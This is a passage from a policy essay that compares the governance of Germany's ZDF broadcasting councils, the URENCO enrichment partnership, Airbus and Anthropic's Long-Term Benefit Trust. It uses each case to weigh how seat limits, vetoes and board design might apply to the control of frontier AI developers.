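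The Federal Constitutional Court limited state-linked members to one third of each council, which means at least two independent members for every state-linked one. In 1989 Bavaria's constitutional court had accepted four government seats out of nine on an earlier Administrative Council, reasoning that federalism divides the state's influence because the seats belong to different governments. Kirchberg objected that party ties join those governments together again. The federal court shared this concern. It held that removing the politicians' joint veto was not enough, because parties also coordinate through informal groups that no law can effectively regulate. The one-third limit also applies to committees, which largely settle the councils' decisions in advance.

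The court left the three-fifths rules alone because its objection was to who held the seats. A third of the members can block a decision only if it requires more than two thirds of the votes, so anyone who copies the limit has to check it against the voting threshold. On a board of seven, the limit allows two political members, who can block a decision that requires six votes but not one that requires five.

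The court classified people as state-linked by their function. It counted anyone who has political decision-making power or competes for an office that carries it: ministers, members of parliament, political appointees, mayors, and the delegates of parties and municipalities. It did not count judges or people from universities and chambers of commerce, who may hold public posts but do not typically compete for votes. Ordinary party members may take an independent seat, but leading party officials may not.

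The court made four further demands:

- Governments may not control who fills the independent seats. They can reject a group's nominee only in exceptional cases, for a specific legal reason.
- Nobody may give members instructions or dismiss them without an important reason. Under the old treaty, governments, parties and religious communities could recall their delegates at any time.
- The public must be able to find out who sits on the councils and committees, what is on the agenda and, at least in substance, what the members discussed and decided.
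- The law must keep the largest associations from holding the same seats forever, so that smaller and newer groups get a turn.

The judges were unanimous on most of this, but the openness requirement passed only 5–3. They let the old rules stand until mid-2015 because they considered it worse to leave the broadcaster without working supervisors than to keep badly chosen ones.

Justice Paulus dissented in part. Broadcasters are supposed to monitor the government, so he would have kept ministers and premiers off the Administrative Council and allowed them at most a sixth of the Television Council. He saw less danger in members of parliament and party delegates, because they do not run a government. His position was practical, since almost none of Germany's regional broadcasters had state executives on their administrative councils. He also doubted that the judgment would do much to stop another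 premier from choosing an editor.

### The circles of friends

Council members used to prepare for meetings in two "circles of friends", one close to the Christian Democrats and the other to the Social Democrats. According to Paulus, all but one member of the Television Council belonged to a circle, and the official sessions largely followed what the circles had arranged. A union or church delegate who stayed out gave up any influence. Paulus conceded that the circles may have kept the programs from favoring one side.

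The three-fifths rule encourages such groups to bargain. If two groups each have about half the seats, neither can elect anyone alone, and the easiest deal is to share out the posts. The court saw the compromises that a three-fifths vote requires as a safeguard of diversity, but Italian parties divided up RAI through similar compromises.

The majority expected that the circles would no longer automatically mirror the parties once there were fewer politicians on the councils, but Paulus expected the circles to keep control. The most direct evidence comes from Leonhard Dobusch, who held the council's new internet seat and blogged about its meetings despite resistance, according to the awards booklet of the Grimme-Preis (2019). He titled a 2017 post "Circles of friends elect administrative councils" and cited it again in the slides for *Chaos im Fernsehrat*, his talk at 35C3 in December 2018.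 The circles had therefore survived the reform and still mattered in elections that require a three-fifths majority. This is one member's account from the first years after the reform, so it does not show whether the circles have weakened since.

The 2021 election of a director general is harder to interpret. After two inconclusive ballots, reported by Tagesspiegel, one candidate, Tina Hassel, withdrew. Norbert Himmler then won 57 of the 60 votes, according to World Screen's *Norbert Himmler Elected as New ZDF Director-General*. The ballot was secret, and the result could have come from either two blocs that each lacked the necessary 36 votes or an honest disagreement about two good candidates.

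### The councils in 2026

The states last amended the treaty in March 2025. Its current text, Gesetze Bayern's *ZDF-Staatsvertrag* (1991), gives politicians exactly a third of the seats on each council, 20 of 60 on the Television Council and four of 12 on the Administrative Council. It also gives the director general a directorate that decides important matters by majority. He can still decide a particular case alone, but he must tell the councils at their next meeting. The Television Council re-elected Himmler as director general on 13 March 2026, according to EBU's *Norbert Himmler re-elected as Director General of ZDF* (2026).

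A repeat of the Brender vote would now be harder to organize. Senior appointments need a bare majority on the Administrative Council, seven of 12 votes, so opponents need six to block one. A premier who could count on two of the four state delegates would have to find four allies among the eight elected members, whereas Koch's side needed two.

The Television Council now meets in public, but its committees normally meet behind closed doors. The treaty requires the council and its committees to publish agendas a week ahead, and attendance lists and summaries of the main results afterwards, but the circles do not have to publish anything.

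### Balancing parties or limiting them together

The rules for the US Federal Election Commission and the Sanders bill limit how many seats each party can hold, but two parties can still hold every seat between them. The public then depends on their rivalry for protection. ZDF's rule protects the public even when the parties cooperate, because politicians together have only a third of the votes.

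Suppose two parties secretly agree to divide an AI developer between them. If one holds four seats on a seven-member board and the other holds three, they can approve anything. If politicians may hold only two seats, and each of the other five members independently has a 30% chance of going along with the deal, the parties get the five votes needed for approval 16.3% of the time. They need only one ally to block a decision, which they find 83.2% of the time. Because blocking leaves the default outcome in place, a joint limit protects best where that outcome is safe, such as keeping a model unreleased.

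The limit also weakens accountability to voters, who can punish a premier but not a charity's delegate. This is the best part of Koch's argument. How much it matters at an AI developer depends on the decision. A widely used assistant that answers questions about elections resembles a broadcaster, and candidates should have little say over its instructions. For military uses, voters can reasonably expect an elected government to be responsible. A charter could apply the one-third limit to decisions about the assistant's instructions but not to decisions about military use. In the United States, these seats would be safer if the company's charter established them than if they were on a federal commission, whose members the president may be able to dismiss.

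### Who gets the other seats

Under the limit, two thirds of the seats must go to people outside politics. At ZDF, state laws determine which groups fill the 16 seats for areas of society. A bill in North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament, for example, gave the seat for media and film to three associations jointly. A governing majority can therefore still choose the associations that pick these members, even though it can no longer pick the members itself.

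Those associations have their own interests. Film producers may want to sell programs to ZDF, and newspaper publishers, who also have a seat, compete with it for attention. Paulus thought many groups depended too much on politicians' help with other matters to stand up to them. Former politicians can also take these seats, because the treaty bars most officeholders for only 18 months after they leave office. heise online's *ZDF Television Council* identifies the council's chair, Gerda Hasselfeldt, as a politician from Bavaria's CSU.

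An AI developer might offer board seats to universities, consumer groups, unions, civil liberties organizations and engineering societies. It would have more ways to win them over than a broadcaster, including research grants, free computing power and well-paid jobs. The charter should exclude groups that take the developer's money and bar delegates from working for it for some years after they leave the board. Groups could also be drawn by lot from a long list before each term, so that nobody knows in advance which ones to court. Frequent rotation would leave the board with less experience, which matters when members have to judge technical evidence.

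A charter can make membership of a circle less valuable, though it cannot stop members from meeting privately beforehand. The German court held that the director general must give the same account to every council member, whichever circle they belong to. An AI developer's managers should likewise give all board members the same test results at the same time, so that nobody needs to join a faction to find out what a model can do.

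## URENCO: three countries with vetoes over uranium enrichment

Britain, Germany and the Netherlands must all agree before URENCO, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, can export its technology or change owners. No government can dismiss another's representative, so these vetoes are more secure than any controlled by a president or a parliamentary majority. URENCO has operated under this rule since 1971 and has become one of the world's largest suppliers. The vetoes helped to tighten one export deal and prevented the company's sale, but they did not stop a spy. They also may not cover Britain's 2026 request for help with submarine fuel.

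### The same machines for fuel and bombs

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026). Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and bombs typically use about 90%. To raise the share, URENCO turns uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. The company repeats this in long chains of centrifuges until the gas reaches the concentration the customer ordered.

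Enriching reactor fuel further in the same kind of machine produces bomb material, and most of the work is already done by the time uranium reaches fuel level. The industry measures this work in separative work units (SWU). By its standard formula, making a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 SWU if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. About 143 of those, or 74%, go into reaching 4%, the level used in fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. Producing that much in 90% uranium takes about 5,400 SWU. URENCO can produce 17.2 million SWU a year, enough for roughly 3,200 bombs.

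### A treaty above the company

The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970, and it took effect in July 1971. The treaty put a Joint Committee above the company. Each government has one representative and one vote on the committee, and every decision must be unanimous. The UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971) lists the matters the committee decides. Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* describes how two other groups share control of everything else.

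| Who decides | Members | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee | One representative each for Britain, Germany and the Netherlands | Exports of equipment and material, transfers and licenses of technology, safeguards, secrecy rules, sites of major plants, changes of ownership |
| Shareholders | The British state, the Dutch state, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE jointly, with a third each | Appointing two directors each, and changing the company's structure if all agree |
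| Board | Six directors from the shareholders, a chair they choose unanimously, and two executives | Budgets, investments, major contracts and senior appointments |

Germany therefore has a veto on the committee but owns no shares. The committee takes no part in daily operations, but it can issue directives on the matters on its list, which the company must carry out. The committee also approved the financial terms of major contracts until URENCO had built its first 350 tonnes of capacity, a small fraction of what it has today.

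The vetoes are hard to escape because no member may enrich uranium commercially by centrifuge outside the partnership, and none could give the required one year's notice of withdrawal during the first ten years. A government that leaves must continue to protect the technology and accept safeguards until the parties agree on new arrangements.

### Brazil and the Dutch conditions

In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil nuclear reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology, and URENCO was to supply fuel. Brazil was under military rule and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. Reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Many members of the Dutch parliament wanted Brazil to accept international storage of that plutonium before any fuel left Europe, but the British and German governments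 were ready to proceed on weaker terms.

Producing the fuel in Britain instead of the Netherlands would not have removed the Dutch veto, because the committee must approve exports from any member's territory. The partners also could not lawfully leave before July 1982. In 1978 the Dutch government consented after Brazil gave further assurances about the plutonium, though these did not satisfy all the critics in parliament.

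The veto thus brought better terms without ending the deal. It also caused Brazil little delay, since the first of the German reactors did not start up until 2000. But the dispute involved only one government holding out against two allies over a single customer, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a partner thought its own survival depended on an export.

### The engineer who took the designs home

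Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for an Amsterdam engineering firm, a subcontractor to URENCO's Dutch partner. In 1974 he helped translate German centrifuge documents at Almelo. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with knowledge of the designs and the companies that made the parts. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) reports that secret nuclear programs in Pakistan, Libya and Iran later used the technology. Iraqi agents also stole centrifuge know-how in this period.

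The treaty required the committee's unanimous consent to move centrifuge information abroad. Khan took the information without asking for consent, so the committee had no chance to block him. Joint development may have made this easier, because it gave Khan, an employee of a Dutch subcontractor, a reason to read German designs.

Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time of the leak, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that the agency could keep watching him. If Lubbers was right, the United States helped decide how the Netherlands handled the leak, even though it had no seat on the committee.

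The governments later tightened security, and by the mid-1990s they had a common system for protecting data, supported by their counterintelligence and police services. Hibbs and Rengifo explain that the centrifuges are now "black boxes" to the companies that run them. A separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), designs and makes the machines, and the plants' operators do not learn what is inside. A few regulators and builders see limited parts of the design under formal agreements. These measures are a far more direct remedy for the weakness Khan exploited than another vote would be.

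### A sale that every shareholder wanted

By May 2013 all of URENCO's shareholders were willing to sell. Britain wanted to reduce its debt, and E.ON and RWE had been looking to sell for over a decade. The Netherlands had preferred to keep its one-third stake, but changed its position because the others' plans threatened the public majority. The Dutch government's *Government wishes to sell shares in URENCO* (2013) explained that the British and Dutch stakes together were enough for the two states to supervise the company. If Britain sold, the Dutch state would be a minority owner among private investors.

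Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale would add little danger, because the governments, not the shareholders, were responsible for protecting the technology. The Dutch government was less confident and wanted the treaty governments to be able to vet buyers, strip them of their votes and dismiss directors who put security at risk. Officials from the other shareholders' countries warned that buyers would find these terms unattractive.

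The voting rule gave the Dutch good reason to worry. Because decisions must be unanimous, any one government can stop an export, but all three must agree to order the company to act. One government alone therefore cannot force a careless owner to improve security. In answers to parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2017), the economics minister described the public majority as a guarantee that URENCO would carry out the committee's decisions.

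The parties agreed in 2013 that nobody would sell until they had secured the public interest in some other way. In the summer of 2016, the three governments agreed to combine a new Dutch law with a new company structure. Germany insisted that the structure rule out a stock market listing, because it doubted that German law gave it enough power to screen and remove shareholders in a listed company. Britain and the Netherlands could have accepted a listing under certain conditions.

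E.ON and RWE wrote to the minister on 13 October 2016 to reject the plan, mainly because of the ban, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2016). Changing the structure required every shareholder's consent, so the two utilities, which together held a third of the shares, blocked a plan that three governments had approved. The minister withheld the bill from parliament, and the planned sale did not go ahead.

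More than three years of talks had ended in gridlock, but the default outcome was tolerable because the company kept its owners and went on enriching uranium. Shareholders who could not get their money out bore most of the cost. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then made a European supplier more valuable, which nobody in the talks could have counted on.

Germany may now buy the utilities' third. Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026) cites a November 2026 report in *Welt* that the government was willing to pay €4 billion. The government's motive was geostrategic, according to taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026), and neither the government nor the utilities would comment. The purchase would remove the private veto that stopped the 2016 package. It would also leave no private shareholder to object if the three governments wanted to put political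 aims ahead of the business.

### Growth and new treaties

URENCO earned €2.1 billion in revenue and €249 million in net income in 2025, and it supplied more than 50 customers in over 20 countries. Its order book grew from €21.3 billion at the end of 2025 to €27.3 billion by 30 June 2026, according to Urenco's *Half year 2026 unaudited financial results* (2026). First-half revenue fell from €830 million in 2025 to €645 million in 2026, which the company attributes largely to the timing of deliveries. It plans to expand its capacity by more than a quarter, or 4.6 million SWU, by 2036, partly because data centers need more electricity.

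Before that, capacity had barely changed for over a decade. It was 16.9 million SWU in 2012 and 17.2 million in 2025. *URENCO 1970‒2020*, by the Dutch anti-nuclear documentation center Laka, describes a market with large overcapacity and a shrinking order book at URENCO. The company therefore had little reason to build, and vetoes are unlikely to have caused the lack of growth.

The partners extended their rules by treaty whenever the technology crossed a new border:

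- The Treaty of Washington (1992) applied the Almelo conditions to a URENCO plant in the United States, which opened in New Mexico in 2010.
- The Treaty of Cardiff (2005) let the French nuclear company Areva, now Orano, buy half of ETC. A committee of four governments, including France, oversees the centrifuge technology.
- The Treaty of Paris (2011) prepared for a French-owned plant in the United States with ETC's centrifuges.

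These treaties let the governments add partners without giving up control of the technology, but ratifying them took time. The Dutch parliament debated the Cardiff treaty for two years before ratifying it, while Britain and Germany did so quickly.

### Britain's request for submarine fuel

On 29 June 2026, URENCO announced that Britain had formally asked it to help rebuild a supply of reactor fuel for defense. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The Treaty of Almelo forbids URENCO from making such uranium for nuclear weapons, but submarine reactors are not nuclear weapons.

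Britain would probably build a separate plant for military enrichment outside URENCO, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). The ban on competing with the partnership covers only commercial enrichment, so the treaties give the partners no explicit power to stop it. They could still withhold the centrifuges through their votes in ETC, which URENCO and Orano own equally. Germany has no shares of its own and would presumably have to work through the utilities.

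In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, Dutch foreign minister Berendsen (2026) told parliament that when the partners founded URENCO, Britain reserved the right to use the technology for national defense, and that the company was obliged to cooperate. The panel could not tell whether anyone had documented that reservation in 1970. Germany had made no public statement by the time of the panel's July analysis.

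This is the clearest case at URENCO of influence shifting to where the public can't see it. A decision about weapons-grade uranium could become a vote inside a centrifuge company, and the panel questions how much of it the public would see. The Joint Committee is hardly more open, since its discussions are confidential. An AI treaty could leave a similar gap if it banned "weapons" but allowed a member to use the shared model for military planning. The published treaty should include any right that one member keeps for its own armed forces, along with the limits on that right.

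### Would unanimity work for frontier AI?

Requiring unanimity makes it very unlikely that anyone could win approval by capturing keyholders, but it lets a single captured keyholder block a decision. URENCO could tolerate that risk under four conditions, which frontier AI only partly meets.

The list of reserved decisions is short, and most of the items are easy to recognize. A cylinder of uranium either crosses a border or doesn't, and the committee can decide whether to allow it without knowing much about the company's other business. Releasing an AI model's weights and giving a foreign army access are similar in this respect. Changes to a model's instructions are different, because developers make them often and a small edit can be harmless or far-reaching. URENCO's early oversight of contracts also lapsed as the company grew, whereas an AI developer's models are likely to need more scrutiny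 as they become more capable.

Enrichment capacity takes years to expand. URENCO approved the second stage of its Almelo expansion in 2025 and expects it to open in 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). A six-month dispute between partners would take up a tenth of that period, but it could use up an AI developer's entire lead over a rival. A partner in an AI developer could therefore extract much larger concessions by threatening to withhold consent. A deadline for agreement might help, provided that the model stays unreleased if the partners miss it.

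The three governments were allies of similar standing, and each brought its own centrifuge research to the partnership. No such balance exists in AI. The United States controls about 75% of the world's computing power, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which argues for a partnership among countries that cannot compete alone. Equal vetoes would be easier to negotiate within such a group than with the United States, which could reject a deal and still have the best models.

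URENCO's commercial board can keep the plants running while governments disagree. An AI developer could give its board the same freedom over prices, staff and ordinary customers. But training a more capable model for internal use may be the most dangerous step of all, so it would have to go on the reserved list, even though URENCO leaves investment decisions of this kind to its board.

Stolen model weights are also easier to use than stolen centrifuge designs. The designs Khan stole saved Pakistan years of research, but the country still had to buy special parts, build a plant and learn to run it. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only suitable computers. Suppose each government that holds a copy independently has a 3% chance of having it stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft rises from 3% with one holder to 8.7% with three. Vetoes over official transfers would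 not reduce that risk. A member that left the project could also take a working copy with it, despite any promise of secrecy.

URENCO's black boxes are therefore a better model for AI than its voting rule. One custodian could hold the weights in guarded data centers, and the member governments could use the model without being able to copy it. Inspectors would need enough access to check for tampering, and any one member should be able to order an inspection, because a member cannot use a veto to force anyone to fix bad security. The host country could still seize the computers. Splitting the decryption keys among members, as William MacAskill proposes for an international project, would make the seized computers less useful, at least until the model is running.

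URENCO does not seem to have inspired a detailed proposal for AI. MacAskill's plan borrows weighted votes from Intelsat instead, but like URENCO it gives partner countries real influence over a small number of decisions. Forethought, which published the plan, argues that this influence can give those countries most of the benefits. URENCO's other decisions are left to a board on which no country's appointees have a majority, while under MacAskill's plan the United States would direct the project from day to day. A short list of vetoes protects the junior partners much less when the senior partner also runs the company and decides what information they receive before they vote.

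## Airbus: from shared national control to a limited state role

France and Germany once balanced each other inside Airbus almost as strictly as URENCO's three governments do under their treaty. In 2013 they gave up the right to choose the company's directors and managers, and kept special vetoes mainly over missiles and other sensitive defense work. Formal state control is now much weaker, but governments still buy Airbus's military products and lend it money, and nationality still matters when it fills its top posts.

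### The pact of 2000

French, German and Spanish aerospace companies merged in July 2000 to form EADS, which renamed itself after its Airbus subsidiary in 2014. EADS's *Business, Legal and Corporate Responsibility 2005* (2006) describes the pact between the merged companies' owners. At the end of 2005, a French block and a German block each held 29.89% of the shares. The German block belonged to the carmaker DaimlerChrysler, while the French state and Lagardère, a private media group, each owned half of the French block. Spain's state holding company held 5.47%.

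These shareholders pooled their votes in a Dutch company. The French and German blocks each named four of its nine directors, including a chairman and a chief executive, and the ninth director was Spanish. Every decision took six votes, so even with the Spanish director's support, neither block could pass one without a vote from the other. Some matters also required both blocks to consent in advance.

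The French state had another veto inside its own block. If its representatives opposed a strategic alliance, an acquisition or sale above €500 million, or certain large share issues, all four French directors of the Dutch company had to vote no, which left at most five votes in favor. The French state, with about 15% of the shares, could therefore stop a deal that every other shareholder wanted. The German government, which owned no shares directly, had no equivalent right and relied on DaimlerChrysler to protect German interests.

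If the French state's veto caused a deadlock on anything except missiles, DaimlerChrysler could make the French block buy all its shares in the company at an average market price. At the end of 2005, this would have cost nearly €8 billion. The clause discouraged casual vetoes, but at an AI developer it would also penalize a government for blocking a dangerous release.

Nationality determined who held the top posts. FlightGlobal reported that Arnaud Lagardère and DaimlerChrysler's Manfred Bischoff were joint chairmen, above two chief executives, Philippe Camus and Rainer Hertrich, who had run the main French and German companies before the merger. Production was also divided by country. Workers in Toulouse assembled the A380 airliner using wings from Wales, tail parts from Spain and fuselage sections from France and Germany. The planes then flew to Hamburg to have their cabins fitted. Each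 country had jobs to defend, much as each Italian party had its own channel at RAI.

### Wires that did not fit

In June 2006 Airbus announced that A380 deliveries would slip by six to seven months, the second delay in about a year. EADS shares fell 26% in a day. In October the company announced a further delay of roughly a year, bringing the total to about two years, and estimated that the delays would reduce its operating profit by €4.8 billion between 2006 and 2010. Singapore Airlines received the first plane in October 2007.

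Workers in Toulouse had found that bundles of wiring from Hamburg did not fit. Each plane contained about 500 kilometers of wire, and airlines had ordered different cabins. To save weight, engineers had replaced some of the copper with aluminum, which cannot bend as tightly. Designers in Germany and Spain were also using an older version of the design software than designers in France and Britain. The versions exchanged data badly, so a change at one site did not always appear correctly in the shared digital model.

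The pact probably made these technical problems harder to find and fix, though it did not cause them. Airbus had been a consortium of national companies until 2001, and its factories still used their own methods. Imposing one system meant telling one country's engineers to adopt another country's, and each chief executive was backed by a national shareholder. In 2005, while the A380 was being tested, the two sides argued for months over the powers of the next pair of chief executives.

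Boeing's 787 was also delayed, reaching its first customer in 2011, more than three years late, although Boeing had one chief executive and no national blocks. Like Airbus, Boeing had spread the work among distant factories, some of which sent unfinished sections. Dividing the work on a new aircraft this way is risky under any ownership, so the pact looks like a contributing cause of the A380 delays rather than the main one.

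EADS kept its dual leadership at first after the crisis. On 2 July 2006 EADS (2006) announced the resignations of its French co-chief executive, Noël Forgeard, and Airbus's German chief, Gustav Humbert. Another Frenchman, Louis Gallois, replaced Forgeard alongside the German co-chief executive, Tom Enders. Christian Streiff replaced Humbert but left after about 100 days, having failed to get the freedom he wanted to reorganize Airbus.

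In July 2007 President Nicolas Sarkozy and Chancellor Angela Merkel announced in Toulouse that EADS would have a single chief executive, Gallois, and a single chairman, the German Rüdiger Grube. Enders moved to Airbus. This gave the company a clearer chain of command, but the two countries still divided the top posts between them. They swapped posts in 2012, when Enders became chief executive and Lagardère became chairman.

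They also kept the votes balanced when the ownership changed. In February 2007 DaimlerChrysler agreed to transfer a third of its 22.5% stake to a group of private and public investors but keep the voting rights to those shares, according to EADS's *Registration Document 2012* (2013). The parties confirmed the arrangement in 2010 after a meeting at the German chancellery. Germany thus helped preserve the balance of power in the company, although its federal government had no direct stake.

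### The BAE merger

In September 2012 EADS and BAE Systems, Britain's largest defense company, disclosed talks about a merger that would have given EADS shareholders 60% of the combined company. The three governments most involved wanted different things:

- Britain wanted to keep other governments from controlling a company that did secret work for the British and American armed forces. The Local's *Berlin and Paris revamp strategic EADS holdings* (2012) also reported its concern about undue state influence.
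- France wanted to keep a stake and would not rule out buying more shares.
- Germany wanted parity with France, as well as protection for German jobs and sites.

The companies abandoned the merger on 10 October, the deadline under British takeover rules for announcing firm terms or seeking more time. Neither company's shareholders had voted on it. Executives mainly blamed the German government, and Connectivity Business' *EADS reveals significant changes in state shareholder structure and governance* (2012) likewise said that the German state had "scotched" the $45 billion deal.

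Germany's influence came from EADS's need for German military orders, export licenses and development loans, not from a seat in the Dutch company. In a separate dispute around that time, Germany held back about €600 million of a promised loan for the A350 airliner because it wanted more of the work. The takeover deadline made a refusal even easier, because the merger would lapse unless the governments agreed, so Germany could block it by continuing to withhold its support.

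The deal might have failed even with German approval. Invesco, BAE's largest shareholder, had publicly objected to it, and BAE's other investors could have voted it down. Germany may also have had good reasons to refuse, since Airbus later prospered without BAE. But Germany never had to defend them in a recorded vote. An AI developer's charter could require any government that opposes a merger or release to object in writing. A minister could still telephone the chief executive, but the directors would have grounds to disregard any objection that a government had not put in writing.

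### The reform of 2013

Less than two months after the merger failed, the company and its main shareholders agreed to replace the pact. In the EADS (2012) announcement, Enders promised that managers would run operations "without any outside interference from specific shareholders". Shareholders approved the new rules on 27 March 2013. The reform also gave Germany a direct stake for the first time (DW, *New EADS shareholdings*, 2012), though the German government agreed to limits on what it could do with the shares.

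| | Under the original pact | After the 2013 reform |
|---|---|---|
| State holdings | France about 15%, Spain about 5%, no direct German stake | About 12% each for France and Germany and 4% for Spain, with a combined total below 30% |
| Other shareholders | Restrictions on hostile buyers within the pact | No more than 15%, alone or acting together |
| Choosing directors | French and German blocks named four each | The board proposes candidates and shareholders elect them |
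| Choosing managers | Each block named a chief executive, until 2007 | The board appoints one chief executive |
| Large deals | Each block could veto them | Eight of twelve directors must approve those above €800 million |

Under the new rules, no state may name directors or managers, and active civil servants cannot join the board. At least nine of the twelve directors must be independent. The board needs eight votes to appoint or dismiss the chair or chief executive, or to move the headquarters. To keep boycotts from blocking these decisions, EADS lowers the quorum to eight at the next meeting if too few directors attend the first, though all eight must then agree.

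The governments did keep a joint veto over some changes to the company's articles. These changes need 75% of the votes cast, so shareholders with more than 25% can block them, and France, Germany and Spain now have 26% between them. Their 2013 agreement commits all three to vote against any change to the articles unless France and Germany both support it. Either of those two governments can therefore block these changes with the others' votes, even though the announcement had ruled out vetoes for individual shareholders. This protects the reform from a future buyer, but it also makes the states' remaining privileges hard to remove.

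### Separate companies for sensitive defense work

EADS put certain sensitive French military assets into one subsidiary and certain German ones into another. Each government can approve or reject three outside directors on its subsidiary's board, but it cannot propose candidates. This lets a government keep out someone it considers a security risk without letting it install a loyalist. A government could still come close to choosing a director by rejecting one candidate after another. A similar rule for an AI developer should therefore limit the number of rejections or require reasons that a court can review.

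The arrangement also affects the parent company's board, which must include two directors from each subsidiary. Four of its twelve members therefore need a government's approval. Five directors can block a decision that requires eight votes. If all four voted together, and each of the other eight independently had a 30% chance of siding with them, they would have enough votes to block such a decision 94% of the time, but enough to approve one only 19% of the time. Assuming that the four would vote together is pessimistic, because France and Germany often disagree and every director has a duty to the company.

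France has extra rights over nuclear weapons systems. It can veto a sale of the ballistic missile business. If an outsider acquires more than 15% of the parent, France can also use its veto and then buy the business. It has similar rights over nuclear missiles launched from aircraft. Spain obtained only a promise to negotiate a security agreement. In a side agreement, EADS committed to consulting the French state before voting its large stake in Dassault Aviation, which makes France's fighter jets.

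Most of these powers are clearly limited. France can block the sale of a missile business without having a say in how many airliners Airbus builds. State-approved directors on the main board make that limit less clear, and an AI developer could leave them out.

### Airbus since the reform

France and Germany now each own 11% of Airbus, and Spain owns 4%, according to a company brochure. The company delivered 793 commercial aircraft in 2025 and had a record 8,754 on order at the end of the year, according to Airbus (2026). Its revenue was €73.4 billion, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Airbus Group*, compared with €49.1 billion in 2011.

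The reform probably helped Airbus by clarifying managers' authority, but other causes were at least as important. Airbus had launched its best-selling A320neo in 2010, before the reform, and Boeing lost ground after two crashes of its 737 MAX. The new rules did not prevent serious misconduct. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle bribery investigations in France, Britain and the United States, some of which covered conduct after 2013.

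Nationality is still an issue at Airbus. The 2013 rules required the board to prefer the best candidate but also to maintain the balance of nationalities among its directors. Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026) reported in *Airbus* that the executive ranks have become more German. Germans now run commercial aircraft, defense and space, finance, and human resources, while the chief executive, Guillaume Faury, and the head of helicopters are French. On 1 October 2026 Amparo Moraleda, who is Spanish, succeeded the German René Obermann as chair. The two other directors named in *Airbus stellt Verwaltungsrat personell neu auf* (2026), the heads of the chip-equipment maker ASML and the tire company Michelin, are both French.

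The analyst Claire Martel argues in Atlantico's *Airbus : Lars Wagner, l'Allemand qui pourrait succéder à Faury* (2026) that each German appointment is legitimate but that together they shift the company's center of gravity. Wagner, who runs the commercial aircraft business, is a favorite to succeed Faury, whose future the board will decide in 2027. None of this shows that Berlin ordered the appointments, because a company that promotes able Germans could end up with the same executives as one that yields to German pressure.

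Governments have more obvious influence over Airbus as customers than as shareholders. Their joint fighter project, FCAS, collapsed in 2026, and Airbus began looking for new partners, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus Defense Boss Seeks ‘Significant Positioning’ On Future Fighter*. *Airbus verteidigt Aus von Eurofighter-Nachfolger FCAS* (2026) reported that Obermann, then still chair, called ending the project the right step. Such a project needs government funding even when governments' rights as shareholders are limited.

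### Could an AI developer separate its sensitive work?

An AI developer could create a subsidiary for models trained on secret data, versions adapted for intelligence or military use, and the data centers that run them. The government could approve some of the subsidiary's directors and veto its sale, as France can with the missile business. The parent would keep the consumer assistant, so a president would have no vote on what it told voters.

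Military work would be harder to separate at an AI developer, because a military model and a consumer assistant may share nearly everything, whereas missiles and airliners are different products. Developers usually train one general model and then adapt it. If that model can break into computer networks, the parent company has the dangerous capability before it sends a copy to the subsidiary. The developer could instead train all its advanced models in the protected subsidiary, but the government's veto would then cover the most important part of the business.

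A compromise would be to separate models by what they can do. The developer would keep every new model in the protected company until outside testers had measured its abilities. Models below a published limit could go to the commercial business. Models above it would stay in the protected company unless several keyholders agreed to release them or to let the commercial business use them internally. The testers would need protection from both managers and ministers, because a result below the limit would let a model move without a vote.

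The subsidiary would also need keyholders whom the government could not reject. Airbus's defense companies protect state secrets from outsiders, so it makes sense for the state to have a veto over their directors. But directors who need the government's approval should not decide alone whether AI can be used against the country's own citizens. As in a national AGI project, those uses would also need consent from people outside the executive branch, perhaps judges.

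## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a private body that can elect four of the seven directors of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Those four can replace the chief executive if they vote together. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. No government or investor appoints them, whereas at Airbus governments can reject some directors of the defense subsidiaries. No public dispute has tested the trust's power, and Anthropic's founders and employees can apparently overrule the trust if they act together.

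### One special share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors can therefore delay a profitable but dangerous model. But *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, explains that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the law lets directors consider the public but gives them little incentive to do so.

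In 2023 Anthropic gave the trust a special class of shares, Class T, which pays nothing but lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The trust could elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The increase to three was due by May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever was sooner. That increase came in November 2024, according to the comments on *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*.

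Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though Anthropic says they do so "in consultation with" the company. They also advise the board and management.

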